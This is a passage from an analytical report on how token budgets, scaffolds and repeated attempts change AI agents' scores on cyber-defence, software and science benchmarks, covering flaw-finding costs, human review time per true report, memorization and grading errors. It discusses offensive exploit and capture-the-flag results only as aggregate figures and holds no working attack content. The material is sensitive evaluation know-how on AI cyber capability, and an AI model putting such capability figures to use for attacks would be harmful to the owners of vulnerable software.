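Being able to submit again mattered much more than being told whether the last answer was right. This feedback increased the gain by 3.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 4.0 on TerminalBench, and its effect on eventual success was statistically significant only on SWE-Bench Pro. It helped far more on academic questions. A defender can imitate the condition without feedback by telling her agent to reconsider its work and try again. However, McFadyen and colleagues did not run cyber tasks without feedback, so their study does not show how much AISI's cyber scores depend on the confirmation the agent received.

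The gains without feedback still depend partly on the scoring, which gave credit if any submission was correct. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, counting only the last did not lower them, because models kept correct answers once they found them, though the first submissions were by definition 12.7 points lower. A programmer who keeps the final patch would therefore get the full benefit on such tasks. On TerminalBench, some of the 8.4-point gain may disappear once somebody has to choose one submission. A small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues suggests that a model can choose among the candidates well enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

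Splitting the token budget between runs helped less on software tasks. Ten runs of 3 million tokens beat one run of 30 million by 2.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, and ten runs of 1 million beat one of 10 million by 6.3 points on TerminalBench. With smaller budgets the single run did better, because each run needs enough tokens to make progress. Ten runs overtook it at a total of between 23 and 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro and between 5 and 10 million on TerminalBench.

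The advantage of parallel runs also shrank with newer models. The rank correlation between a model's release date and its gain from parallel runs was −0.73 on TerminalBench and −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro, though six models are too few to show more than a rough trend. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short runs than with one long one. The newest model compared came out in March 2026, so current models may gain even less.

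A defender could match any of these ten-run scores only if she picked a successful run whenever there was one. If she picked at random from the ten, she would do no better on average than with a single short run, but she would pay for ten. For software work without a good way to check the results, she should probably use her tokens for one long run and ask the agent to review its own answer.

### Human time per true finding

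When the model's output is a report, the scarce resource is often the person who reads it. Suppose each run produces a true report with probability *h* and a false one with probability *r*, and that reviewing a report takes *m* minutes. For every true report, the reader goes through (*h* + *r*)/*h* reports, which takes

*m* · (1 + *r*/*h*) minutes.

A model with cheaper tokens but the same ratio of false to true reports takes up just as much of her time.

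Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, describes giving OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines of the Linux kernel's file-sharing code, which contained a flaw he had already found by hand. He ran the model 100 times without tools or a scaffold. It found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no bug in 66 and made a false report in 28. (These counts add up to 102, so at least one must be slightly off.) The model therefore made 4.5 reports for every true one. Heelan could have explained this flaw to a colleague in ten minutes. If reviewing a report also took ten minutes, which nobody measured, finding each true one would take 45 minutes of human time.

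Given about 12,000 lines of code, o3 found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, and Heelan put the ratio of true to false reports at about 1 to 50. At ten minutes per report, a reader would spend about 8.5 hours for each true one. But one of those reports described a similar, previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel code that logs a user off.

The formula doesn't account for duplicate reports. In the first set of runs, all eight true reports described the same flaw, so reading all 36 reports would take six hours and turn up one distinct problem. A reader who knew there was only one flaw could stop at the first true report, after about four reports on average, but a defender with unfamiliar code doesn't know that. She could make fewer runs instead. At a hit rate of 8%, 36 runs have a 95% chance of finding the flaw and produce about 13 reports, which take a little over two hours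 to read. Later runs mostly add duplicates and false reports. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reduced the duplication by telling the model to concentrate on a different file in each run.

False reports have become much rarer since o3. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme in which the company and about 50 partners use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Human reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of the model's reports on open-source projects, all of which it had rated high or critical in severity. They found that 1,587 described real flaws and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. The table compares these figures with Heelan's under two assumed review times.

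| Search | Reports per true finding | Ten minutes per report | One hour per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 3,300 lines | 4.5 | 45 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| o3, 12,000 lines | about 51 | 8.5 hours | 51 hours |
| Mythos Preview, any real flaw | 1.1 | 11 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| Mythos Preview, confirmed high or critical flaw | 1.6 | 16 minutes | 1.6 hours |

The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the newer model. In the set-up that Carlini and colleagues describe, a final agent checks whether each report is real and interesting before any person sees it, while Heelan counted unfiltered output. Ten minutes is also too short for the reviews in Project Glasswing, where reviewers reproduce the problem, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the software's maintainers.

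Even when few reports are false, there can be too many for people to review. Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical severity, and 4,450 of them had not been reviewed. At one hour each, reviewing those would take one person more than two years. Anthropic says the bottleneck is human capacity to triage, report and fix flaws. Five months into the project, only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer, according to the security company VulnCheck.

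When a model searched the OpenBSD operating system for flaws, the run that found the most serious one cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which of about a thousand runs would succeed. The whole search cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

### Which defensive jobs have a cheap check

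Memory errors are the easiest case. They occur when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, and AddressSanitizer stops the program when that happens. An agent can submit an input that triggers the error, and a computer can confirm it in seconds. Carlini and colleagues searched Firefox for bugs with Claude Opus 4.6, and they report that all 112 they sent to its developers were real. For this kind of work, a defender can get close to the full pass@k score by paying for more attempts, because discarding the failures takes almost no effort.

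A reproducible exploit gives similar assurance for some other flaws. If an agent claims that a login page lets strangers in, the analyst can run its script against a copy of the server and see whether she gets in without a password. An exploit also helps show how severe a flaw is, which a crash alone does not establish. Carlini and colleagues found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that looked harmless because of a standard protection. They learned that the protection did not apply there only when they tried to exploit the flaw.

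No such test can confirm that code is free of flaws. In Heelan's first experiment, o3 wrongly reported no bug in about two thirds of its runs. If each run has an 8% chance of finding that flaw, there is a 19% chance that twenty runs will all miss it. A defender does not know the hit rate for a flaw she has never seen.

Access-control logic is harder to check. Suppose a records system lets any nurse open any patient's file. The program doesn't crash, and whether this is a flaw depends on the hospital's rules. Carlini and colleagues say they can validate memory errors almost perfectly but not logic bugs, because a program with a logic bug never does anything that a tool can easily recognise as forbidden. Someone who knows what the software is supposed to allow has to check each report against those rules, which takes time.

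Alert triage, or deciding which security warnings deserve a response, may be where repeated attempts help least. If a doctor's account logs in from abroad, the logs may look the same whether she is at a conference or someone has stolen her password. Ten runs of a model on those logs all lack the fact that would distinguish the two, so agreement among them adds little evidence. Calling the doctor could settle it, but an analyst with hundreds of alerts a day cannot call about each one.

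A defender can only partly check whether a patch worked. Rerunning the original exploit and the software's existing tests is easy and catches patches that do nothing or break something obvious, but not those that block one version of an attack and leave others open. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues knew exactly which flaws they had planted, yet they still had to add tests after manual reviews showed that their checks were accepting incomplete repairs.

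## Whether the same resources improve defensive work

Most of the budget results so far come from attacks on capture-the-flag tasks and simulated networks. A defender may attack her own systems to test them, but much of her work is different. Another $10 of tokens may help her less than it helps an attacker.

Researchers mainly test AI agents on three kinds of defensive work. In an intrusion investigation, the agent tries to work out what an intruder did by searching logs, which are computers' records of logins, programs and network connections. In an audit, it looks for flaws in code without being told where they are. In a repair, it changes the code so that a known attack fails and everything else still works. Some tests combine an audit with a repair.

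### One scaffold for attack and defence

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested models on offensive and defensive tasks with the same ReAct scaffold, changing only the tools. The offensive test was Cybench, with 39 capture-the-flag tasks. The defensive test was 31 questions from Boss of the SOC, a public competition about a website defacement and a ransomware infection at a fictional company. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's network. The agent searched the company's logs with Splunk, a commercial log-search product, and could query outside databases, some of which charge a fee. After a wrong answer it received a hint and could then earn fewer points, so it learned when it was wrong, which an analyst on a real case often does not.

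Each model attempted every task and question three times, usually with a cap of $2.10 per attempt. Kassianik and colleagues then rescored the finished runs, counting any that had cost more than $0.80 as failures.

| Model | Offence, $0.80 | Offence, full budget | Gain in points | Defence, $0.80 | Defence, full budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 91.3% | 93.9% | 2.6 |
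| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 | 73.0% | 73.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 | 74.1% | 81.0% | 6.9 |

The comparison leaves out newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused most Cybench tasks until OpenAI verified the testers' account.

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that offensive scores rise with spending and that defensive scores do not rise in the same way. Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash fit this pattern, but GPT-5.5 gained more on defence than on offence. Part of the contrast also comes from how much room each model had to improve. At $0.80, Opus 4.8 missed 44.4% of the Cybench tasks but only 8.7% of the defensive points. The full budget reduced its shortfall by 42% on offence and 30% on defence. For GPT-5.5, the reductions were about 30% and 27%. Only DeepSeek v4 Flash shows a large difference by this measure, with a 43% reduction on offence and none on defence.

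The defensive cap also covered database fees. One service charged $1.29 for a website's ownership history, so buying a single record put an agent over the $0.80 cap, no matter how little it had reasoned. Some of the defensive gains, perhaps including GPT-5.5's, may therefore come from agents being able to pay for lookups rather than from longer reasoning.

In the only direct test of a larger defensive budget, Kassianik and colleagues reran DeepSeek v4 Flash with a spending cap of $4.20. Its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9% (95% interval for the change: −4.9 to +6.9 points). However, the budget rarely limited the agent. The average run cost $0.47 under the lower cap and $0.42 under the higher one. A separate limit of 250 messages stopped 8 of the 93 runs under the lower cap and 14 under the higher one, so it may have prevented the larger budget from helping.

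### Why more searching may not help

Opus 4.8 got the highest defensive score with about six tool calls per run. DeepSeek v4 Flash made about 48 calls per run and scored 21 points lower. On Cybench, the DeepSeek model did better than Opus 4.8, making about 145 calls per run. It was still solving tasks after more than 800 calls.

Kassianik and colleagues suggest that extra money on Cybench pays for more experiments and more chances to recover from a false start. On the log questions, it often pays for more searches after the agent has missed the important field. A failed exploit often produces an error, showing that the agent should try something else, but a badly chosen log search may return thousands of plausible records without any sign of a mistake. For example, if a hospital's login records identify a computer by name and its network records identify it by number, an agent that searches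 only for the name will miss the network traffic, however many searches it runs.

This explanation is plausible, but the tool counts do not prove it. A struggling model makes more calls, so a high count may be a result of poor performance rather than a cause.

Models' memory of the answers is a more serious problem for the defensive results. The competition data have been public since 2017, and Kassianik and colleagues asked six models the questions without giving them any tools. Opus 4.8 still earned 50.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%, while GPT-5.6 Luna earned 13.1%. In the main test, 23 of the 31 questions came with the answers to earlier ones. Given those answers but no tools, Opus 4.8 reached 74.8%, so it needed the logs for only about a quarter of the points. A model can recall answers on any budget, so memory makes the score look insensitive to budget. Opus 4.8's 2.6-point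 gain is about a tenth of the points for which it needed the logs. Kassianik and colleagues did not run this check on either DeepSeek model, so it is unclear whether memory explains why DeepSeek v4 Flash gained nothing.

The test also has only 31 questions about two incidents, so the 95% interval for Opus 4.8's defensive score runs from 82.7% to 99.5%. The results are some evidence that extra spending on log questions soon stops helping, but they would not justify a hospital's capping every investigation at $0.80.

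### Newer tests of intrusion investigation

Testing a model on newly generated logs makes its memory of published attacks much less useful. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 56 attacks from published reports and hides them in 16.4 million generated log records, less than 0.07% of which belong to an attack. The agent starts with three alerts, only one of them connected to the attack, and writes a report that cites specific records. It gets credit for a step of the attack only if the cited records are enough to establish it. A model that remembers the original incident can't recall which record numbers to cite, because they didn't exist before the test.

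The main comparison used ten of the attacks and eleven models, all in Codex. On average, the agents retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the steps that could be established from the available logs, but cited enough for only 25.0%. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, retrieved enough evidence for 75.5% of the steps and cited enough for 48.2%, so for more than a third of the steps it had evidence for, it left needed evidence out of its report. More searching does not fix these omissions, but checking the report against the search results might.

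The agents also left much of their budget unused. Wang and colleagues allowed 50,000 tokens of model output per run, and the median run with GPT-6 Astra used 9,800. This count excludes input, including text the agent reread. For the OpenAI models, input came to more than 110 times the output, so even a 9,800-token run processed over a million tokens in total. The instructions stated the limit, which may have made the agents cautious. But when MiniMax-M3 was allowed a million output tokens, its median use rose only from 26,000 to 27,100, and about 8% of its runs went past 50,000. A defender would therefore have to tell such an agent to keep looking. Wang and colleagues report only token use for this comparison, not scores.

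A second run may be more useful than a longer one. Wang and colleagues repeated the investigations with different sets of logs. In one comparison, the agents had either all the logs or only those from individual computers. Of the steps that could be established from either set, the agents reported 27.5% with all the logs and 25.9% with the smaller set. The smaller-set reports missed 35.5% of the steps in the full-log reports, so combining each pair would cover about 36%. Some of the difference between the reports probably comes from ordinary variation between runs, so a defender could find more steps by running the same investigation twice. She could also check each claim against the cited records.

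The choice of general scaffold made little difference. With MiniMax-M3, citation scores ranged from 27.1% in Claude Code to 32.3% in a simple ReAct agent, with Codex and OpenCode both at 29.6%. Codex retrieved more evidence than ReAct, but ReAct cited a larger share of what it retrieved.

A scaffold designed around the steps of an investigation may help much more. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that its system succeeded in 85.1% of investigations with the weakest model tested, while the best baseline configuration reached 61.1%. With its best model, the system also cut token use by 32.3%. This 24-point lead in success rate is larger than the 5 to 13 points that tuned scaffolds gained in offensive and code-auditing tests, though the system's own developers measured it. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) also found that a fixed workflow did better than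 open-ended reasoning across 30 tasks. Both results fit the idea that knowing what to search for matters more in this work than searching longer.

Results also depend on the information a model starts with. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that leading models failed badly when they had to find malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints. Anand (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested five models on more than 50 scenarios and found that performance varied with log format and prompt wording. A defender whose logs are in a format the model handles poorly could therefore get worse results than the benchmark, even with the same agent and budget.

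### Finding flaws takes more budget than repairing them

The effect of a larger budget is clearer in code work. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) contains 920 past memory errors from 139 open-source projects. In the full task, the agent has to find a flaw, write an input that crashes the program, and repair the code without breaking the developers' own tests. In the repair-only version, the agent starts with a crashing input and the crash log. The standard limits are $10 and 90 minutes per task.

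Removing the spending cap raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 37.9% to 62.6% on the full task, but only from 84.1% to 85.8% on repair alone. Failures fell by 40% on the full task and 11% on repair. The full task's gain came almost entirely from finding more flaws. Once the agent had produced a crash, it repaired the flaw about 95% of the time, with or without the cap.

Shi and colleagues also varied the limits for four older models on the first 615 flaws. The table shows success rates on the full task.

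| Model | $1 | $2 | $5 | $10 | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 11.0% | 19.2% | 13.9% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 10.6% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4.4% | 8.1% | 14.5% | 20.7% | 8.3% | 15.3% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7% | 11.9% | 17.4% | 22.6% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 22.6% |

(Opus 4.5 had no spending cap in the three timed columns.)

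If the budget had been cut from $10 to $1, every model would have lost more than three quarters of its successes. Sonnet 4.5 had nearly stopped improving at $5, but Opus 4.5 gained more in the last half hour than in the half hour before. The best model also depended on the budget. Opus 4.5 came first without a spending cap but last at $1, because its tokens were expensive. A hospital that could spend only $1 per program would have done better with Gemini 3 Pro than with Opus 4.5.

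This steep fall looks like the fall in offensive scores, and the defensive work is much like the offensive work. An attacker and an auditor both have to find an input that makes the program misbehave, and a crash confirms that they have found one.

Feedback from a failed run also helped. Shi and colleagues gave two models a second attempt at the tasks they had failed, with a summary of the first run and an explanation of why it failed. Opus 4.5's score rose from 34.1% to 41.2% and Sonnet 4.5's from 10.6% to 15.4%. They credit the feedback because they found that agents mostly fail again without it, but they give no success rate for a second attempt without feedback. A defender could supply much of the same information for this kind of flaw, since she can see whether the program crashed and whether its tests still pass.

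An agent can succeed on the full task without fixing the flaw the testers had in mind. Under the standard limits, Opus 4.6's success rate falls from 37.9% to 15.7% if its repair must also stop the original crash. In the other successful cases, it found and fixed a different flaw, which is still useful to a defender but leaves the original one open. Some repairs also only added a check where the program crashed and left the underlying mistake in place.

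### Audits with off-the-shelf agents

CWE-bench comes close to measuring a routine score. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues planted new flaws in real open-source projects to make 250 tasks, covering 185 types of weakness in eight programming languages. The agent is told what the system does and what threats it faces, but not what the flaws are or how many places they affect. The researchers ran eleven models in Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Antigravity, with high reasoning effort, a one-hour limit and no internet access.

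| Model and agent | One attempt | Any of four attempts | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 | $2.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 | $6.03 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenCode | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 | $0.07 |
| GLM 5.3, OpenCode | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 | $1.38 |

Models can therefore finish a lot of defensive work under ordinary limits. Opus 5.5 completed two thirds of the tasks in a single attempt, at under two dollars per attempt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 9.5 points lower at about a fiftieth of the price. If a hospital's programs were similar to the test projects, auditing 1,000 of them weekly with DeepSeek would cost about $2,000 a year. Four DeepSeek attempts cost $0.16 and include a complete repair more often than one Opus 5.5 attempt, though the hospital would have to recognise which repair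 was complete.

Memorization is a smaller concern here than in the Splunk test, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues kept 150 tasks private and the models' scores on the public and private tasks differed by an average of only 2.7 points. However, they did not vary the time limit or run the models in a tuned scaffold, so the benchmark provides a score for routine use but no tuned score to compare it with.

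*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang et al., 2026) reports much lower scores on 353 audit-and-repair tasks. It tested nine models in two general scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and Terminus-2, with a two-hour limit. The best model, GLM-5.3, completed 26.9% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 28.3% in Terminus-2. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25.2% and 26.1%. These differences of about one percentage point are too small to show that either scaffold is better for these models, which agrees with the offensive results for general scaffolds.

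The scores are low partly because the agent has to repair every flaw in a program, and programs average 3.6 flaws each. An agent with an independent 70% chance of repairing each flaw would secure only about 27% of such programs, leaving the rest open to attack. GLM 5.3 ranked last of the eleven models on CWE-bench, so a model's rank on one defensive test may be a poor predictor of its rank on another.

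Luo and colleagues sorted 253 failed repairs by the main cause of failure. In 38%, the agent protected some of the affected code but missed the rest. In another 23%, it misjudged the cause or location of the flaw, and in 21% it overlooked a rule of the application, such as who may change a record. An expert found that 8 of 100 repairs that passed the tests were incomplete. A second review by the agent might catch some of the missed code, but Luo and colleagues did not test this.

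### When the custom scaffold does worse

The choice of scaffold can have opposite effects on attack and repair. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems, and each flaw had earned a bug bounty. In the exploit task, the agent receives a description of the flaw and has to attack it, and in the patch task it has to repair the flaw. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed within three attempts.

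| Model | Scaffold | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Codex | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| o3 | Custom | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Custom | 67.5% | 60.0% |

OpenAI's o4-mini, which Zhang and colleagues ran only in Codex, exploited 32.5% of the flaws and patched 90%. The five models in the custom scaffold had more balanced results, exploiting 37.5% to 67.5% and patching 35% to 60%.

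Zhang and colleagues suggest that Codex and Claude Code did better at repair because they have tools for reading and editing files. The custom agent could only run commands and was limited to 50 model calls, with at most 8,192 tokens of input and output, which left little room for reading a large project. These limits make it a poor substitute for a well-funded evaluator's scaffold. The models are also old. Each of the 40 flaws is worth 2.5 points, but a difference of 27.5 or 55 points on repair is too large to attribute to chance.

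Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher on attack with the custom scaffold than with Claude Code, but much lower on repair. An evaluator who chose the custom scaffold for its exploit score and reused it to measure defence would have underestimated the repair score a Claude Code user could get by 27.5 points.

Finding unknown flaws was again much harder than repairing known ones. No agent succeeded on more than 12.5% of the flaws in BountyBench's detection task.

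### How much a defender loses depends on the job

A smaller budget lowers a defender's score about as much as an attacker's when the defender is looking for unknown flaws, and much less when she is repairing known ones. Based on the Opus 4.6 results from CyberGym-E2E, a $10 cap would lower the score by 1.7 points for a team that only repairs reported flaws, by 24.7 points for a team that starts every job without knowing the flaw, and by about 13 points for a team that splits its jobs evenly between the two. A tighter cap appears to lower log investigation scores only slightly, but this estimate is based mainly on the small Splunk test and on agents that stopped early in *APTInvestBench*.

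Much of this pattern may arise because the tasks are short. The typical correct repair in CyberGym-E2E changes seven lines in one file, and Opus 4.8 answered the Splunk questions with about six tool calls. Offensive scores on short tasks also change little when the budget shrinks. Long defensive jobs, such as tracing an intruder through a hospital network over several months, might benefit from large budgets as much as long attacks do. None of these defensive studies plots scores up to the 50 or 100 million tokens per attempt that AISI has used for attacks, so they cannot show whether this is true.

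## Science tasks

A defender who repairs a server can check the fix within minutes by rerunning the exploit, but a scientist who asks a model for a vaccine design may wait months to learn whether it works. Protective uses of AI in science include designing vaccines and drugs, analysing outbreak data, and screening synthetic DNA orders to make it harder to buy the genes of a dangerous pathogen. A computer can check part of this work, such as whether an analysis runs and gives the same result twice. But establishing whether an antibody binds to a virus requires a laboratory experiment, and establishing whether a drug helps patients requires a clinical trial.

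Slow checks limit the value of extra attempts. Suppose a laboratory can test ten candidate molecules a month, and 5% of a model's candidates work. The laboratory will find one working molecule every two months on average, whether the model proposes ten candidates a month or ten thousand. Extra candidates help only if somebody can pick out the better ones before testing. If a ranking raises the share that work from 5% to 20%, the same laboratory will find two a month on average. A defender looking for memory errors doesn't need a ranking, because she can test every candidate.

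Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that tests of biological risk arguably leave out important physical bottlenecks in developing a weapon. Vaccine teams face physical bottlenecks too, so a high score on written questions can overstate an AI's benefit as well as its danger.

### Checking who orders DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have to identify sequences of concern and assess whether the customer is legitimate, as the Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* explains. To assess a customer, staff look up the person's employer, email address and publications, and search sanctions lists. Acelas and colleagues gave this job to five models, using 41 customer profiles. According to a summary of their preprint, *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026),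 the best model was Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to publication databases and a sanctions list, which had a pass rate of 90%, compared with about 80% for human screeners.

The cost of screening a customer fell from $14.04 to $1.18, of which $0.23 paid for the model's work and the rest for a person to review its report. At the $54 an hour that Acelas and colleagues assumed, the review takes about one minute, compared with nearly 16 minutes for manual screening. A company could spend ten times as much on the model and still pay less than a quarter of the manual cost. It is unclear whether the extra spending would catch more suspicious customers, since the more expensive of the five models did no better than the cheaper ones.

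The added databases improved most of the checks but made one worse. Models with database access ran fewer web searches, so they missed patents and news articles about a customer's earlier work. An off-the-shelf agent with an ordinary web search might have found them.

### Why Claude Code won on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent gets a paper's code and data, installs the software it needs, runs the analysis and answers questions about the output. An outbreak team might want an agent to reproduce somebody else's forecast in the same way before relying on it.

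Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% with Claude Code. Nicholas Carlini ran the Claude Code version, and Kapoor's team validated it. The table combines Kapoor's figures with costs from the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, where each entry is a single run of the whole test.

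| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in points | Cost, CORE-Agent | Cost, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 | $169 | $87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 | $92 | $68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 | $100 | $66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 | $412 | $332 |

Kapoor is unsure why Claude Code won and offers two hypotheses. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with its own product. Alternatively, CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones. Both hypotheses fit the large gain for Opus 4.5 and the loss for Opus 4.1, but neither explains why the older Sonnet 4 also gained 13 points. Claude Code was cheaper with all four models, so it did not win by using a larger budget.

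Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code later rose from 78% to 95% because of better grading. Kapoor's team accepted eight answers that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected, some because of tiny rounding differences, and dropped one task that nobody could reproduce any more. The 42% score was not corrected in this way, so the fair comparison is with 78%. Kapoor notes that these grading errors were much less apparent when the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks.

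CORE-Agent is also a weak stand-in for a well-funded evaluator's scaffold. Kapoor's team designed it to compare models under the same conditions, not to get the best score from any one of them. It did help somewhat, since the leaderboard's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 33% with a general scaffold, nine points below the model's 42% with CORE-Agent. But an evaluator who treated 42% as the model's ceiling would have greatly underestimated it, even though anyone could install the better scaffold. On software tasks, by contrast, METR found no advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own scaffolds.

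### Open-ended research

Reproducing a paper is easier than improving on it. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), agents receive the code and data from five machine-learning papers, with the papers' methods removed, and must invent methods that perform as well. A score of 1 means the agent matched the published result.

| Agent and model | Limits per run | Average score | Parts of the tasks completed |
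|---|---|---|---|
| RG-Agent, GPT-5 | $10, 12 hours | 0.39 | 26.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | $20, 24 hours | 0.24 | 43.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | $20, 24 hours | 0.62 | 62.6% |

Garikaparthi and colleagues built the RG-Agent scaffold and tuned it on three separate tasks. Codex did better than RG-Agent and Claude Code got a lower average score, but the model and the budget changed along with the scaffold. The budget is probably not the main reason for the differences, because giving RG-Agent's best run on each task another $10 and 12 hours did not improve the results, and progress usually stopped after about nine hours. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold.

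Extra attempts made a larger difference. RG-Agent's best result from three runs on each task averaged 0.76, nearly twice its overall average. Only one of the 15 runs improved on the older methods supplied with the code, and it also beat the published method. A researcher could benefit from repeated attempts on these tasks because each comes with a program that scores the result.

An extra tool for running experiments in parallel reduced the average score to 0.13. On one task, the agent started three jobs, mistook their empty logs for failures and cancelled them all after 52 minutes.

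### Scaffolds and attempts in biology and chemistry

*SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows the clearest advantage for a tuned scaffold in biology. Its 146 problems use data on where in a tissue different genes are active. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 38.4% of them in a basic scaffold, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in Latch, a scaffold for biological data. Latch's 13.6-point lead over Claude Code is slightly above the 5 to 13 points that security scaffolds gained over Codex. But the researchers work for LatchBio, which makes Latch, and tested only Opus 4.5 in it.

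| Type of problem | Basic scaffold | Claude Code | Latch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping similar cells | 33.3% | 60.3% | 65.9% |
| Quality control | 21.7% | 30.0% | 55.8% |
| Spatial analysis | 52.9% | 66.7% | 57.4% |

Claude Code achieved most of the possible gain on grouping cells, which takes several rounds of programming. It achieved much less on quality control, where the agent must know which measurements to throw away. In some of these datasets, a sensible rule keeps any cell with at least 5 to 20 active genes, but most models applied a cut-off of 100 to 200, which suits a different technique. Specialist instructions could plausibly correct this mistake, but a better file editor could not. Claude Code scored higher than Latch on spatial analysis, but the difference may be due to chance because there were so few problems of each type.

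With some models, scientists' results depend heavily on which off-the-shelf product they use. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in both Claude Code and Codex on 98 tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14 points higher in Claude Code, and Kimi K3 nearly 7 points higher. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15 points higher in Codex, and Seed2.1 Pro nearly 6 points higher. Averaged across the four models, the two products scored almost the same.

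The two strongest pairings of model and coding agent scored almost the same overall, with 57.4 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and 57.3 for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol led in biology by 54.5 to 51.5, and Opus 5 led in chemistry and materials science by 67.6 to 61.2. Many of the tasks have several acceptable solutions, so Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to grade the work against experts' marking guides. The grading was blind, but the grader may still have given higher scores to answers in its own style.

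*scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 21 questions about data from individual cells. Five models ran both in their developer's own product (Claude Code or Codex) and in the coding agent Pi. Together they succeeded in 40 of 315 runs in their developers' products and 41 of 315 runs in Pi.

Repeated attempts raised the scores, but not in a way that would help a scientist in practice. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code answered correctly in 25.4% of its runs. In three attempts per question, it answered 8 of the 21 questions (38%) correctly at least once, but only 2 every time. A scientist with three conflicting answers wouldn't know which to believe, because many failed runs looked competent. The agents often found the right cells and genes, then drew a conclusion that the data did not support.

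Diks and colleagues also had language models rate each run against a marking guide, which gives some idea of how well a ranking might work. Of the top-rated tenth of runs, 44% had the right answer, compared with 11.7% of all runs. In the earlier laboratory example, that would nearly quadruple the successes from the same number of experiments. However, experts who already knew the right answer wrote the marking guides, and more than half of the top-rated runs were still wrong.

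These tests probably make biology look easier to check than it is. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) excluded a question if its team could not reproduce the published claim or settle on a stable set of acceptable answers, but scientists can't drop questions from their own projects for those reasons.

### Larger budgets in mathematics, academic questions and medicine

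McFadyen and colleagues' capability curves cover three tests outside software and security. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems, which the agent can explore with Python. Humanity's Last Exam covers expert knowledge in many subjects, and HealthBench uses medical conversations that a model grades against doctors' criteria. The models had no tools in the last two tests. The table gives averages over six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

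| Measure | FrontierMath | Humanity's Last Exam | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical budget in tokens | 1 million | 64,000 | 16,000 |
| Expanded budget in tokens | 10 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| Gain from the expanded budget | +11.7 | +11.9 | +0.3 |
| The same gain with correctness feedback | +11.9 | +15.5 | +0.5 |
| The same gain without feedback | +11.4 | +8.3 | +0.1 |
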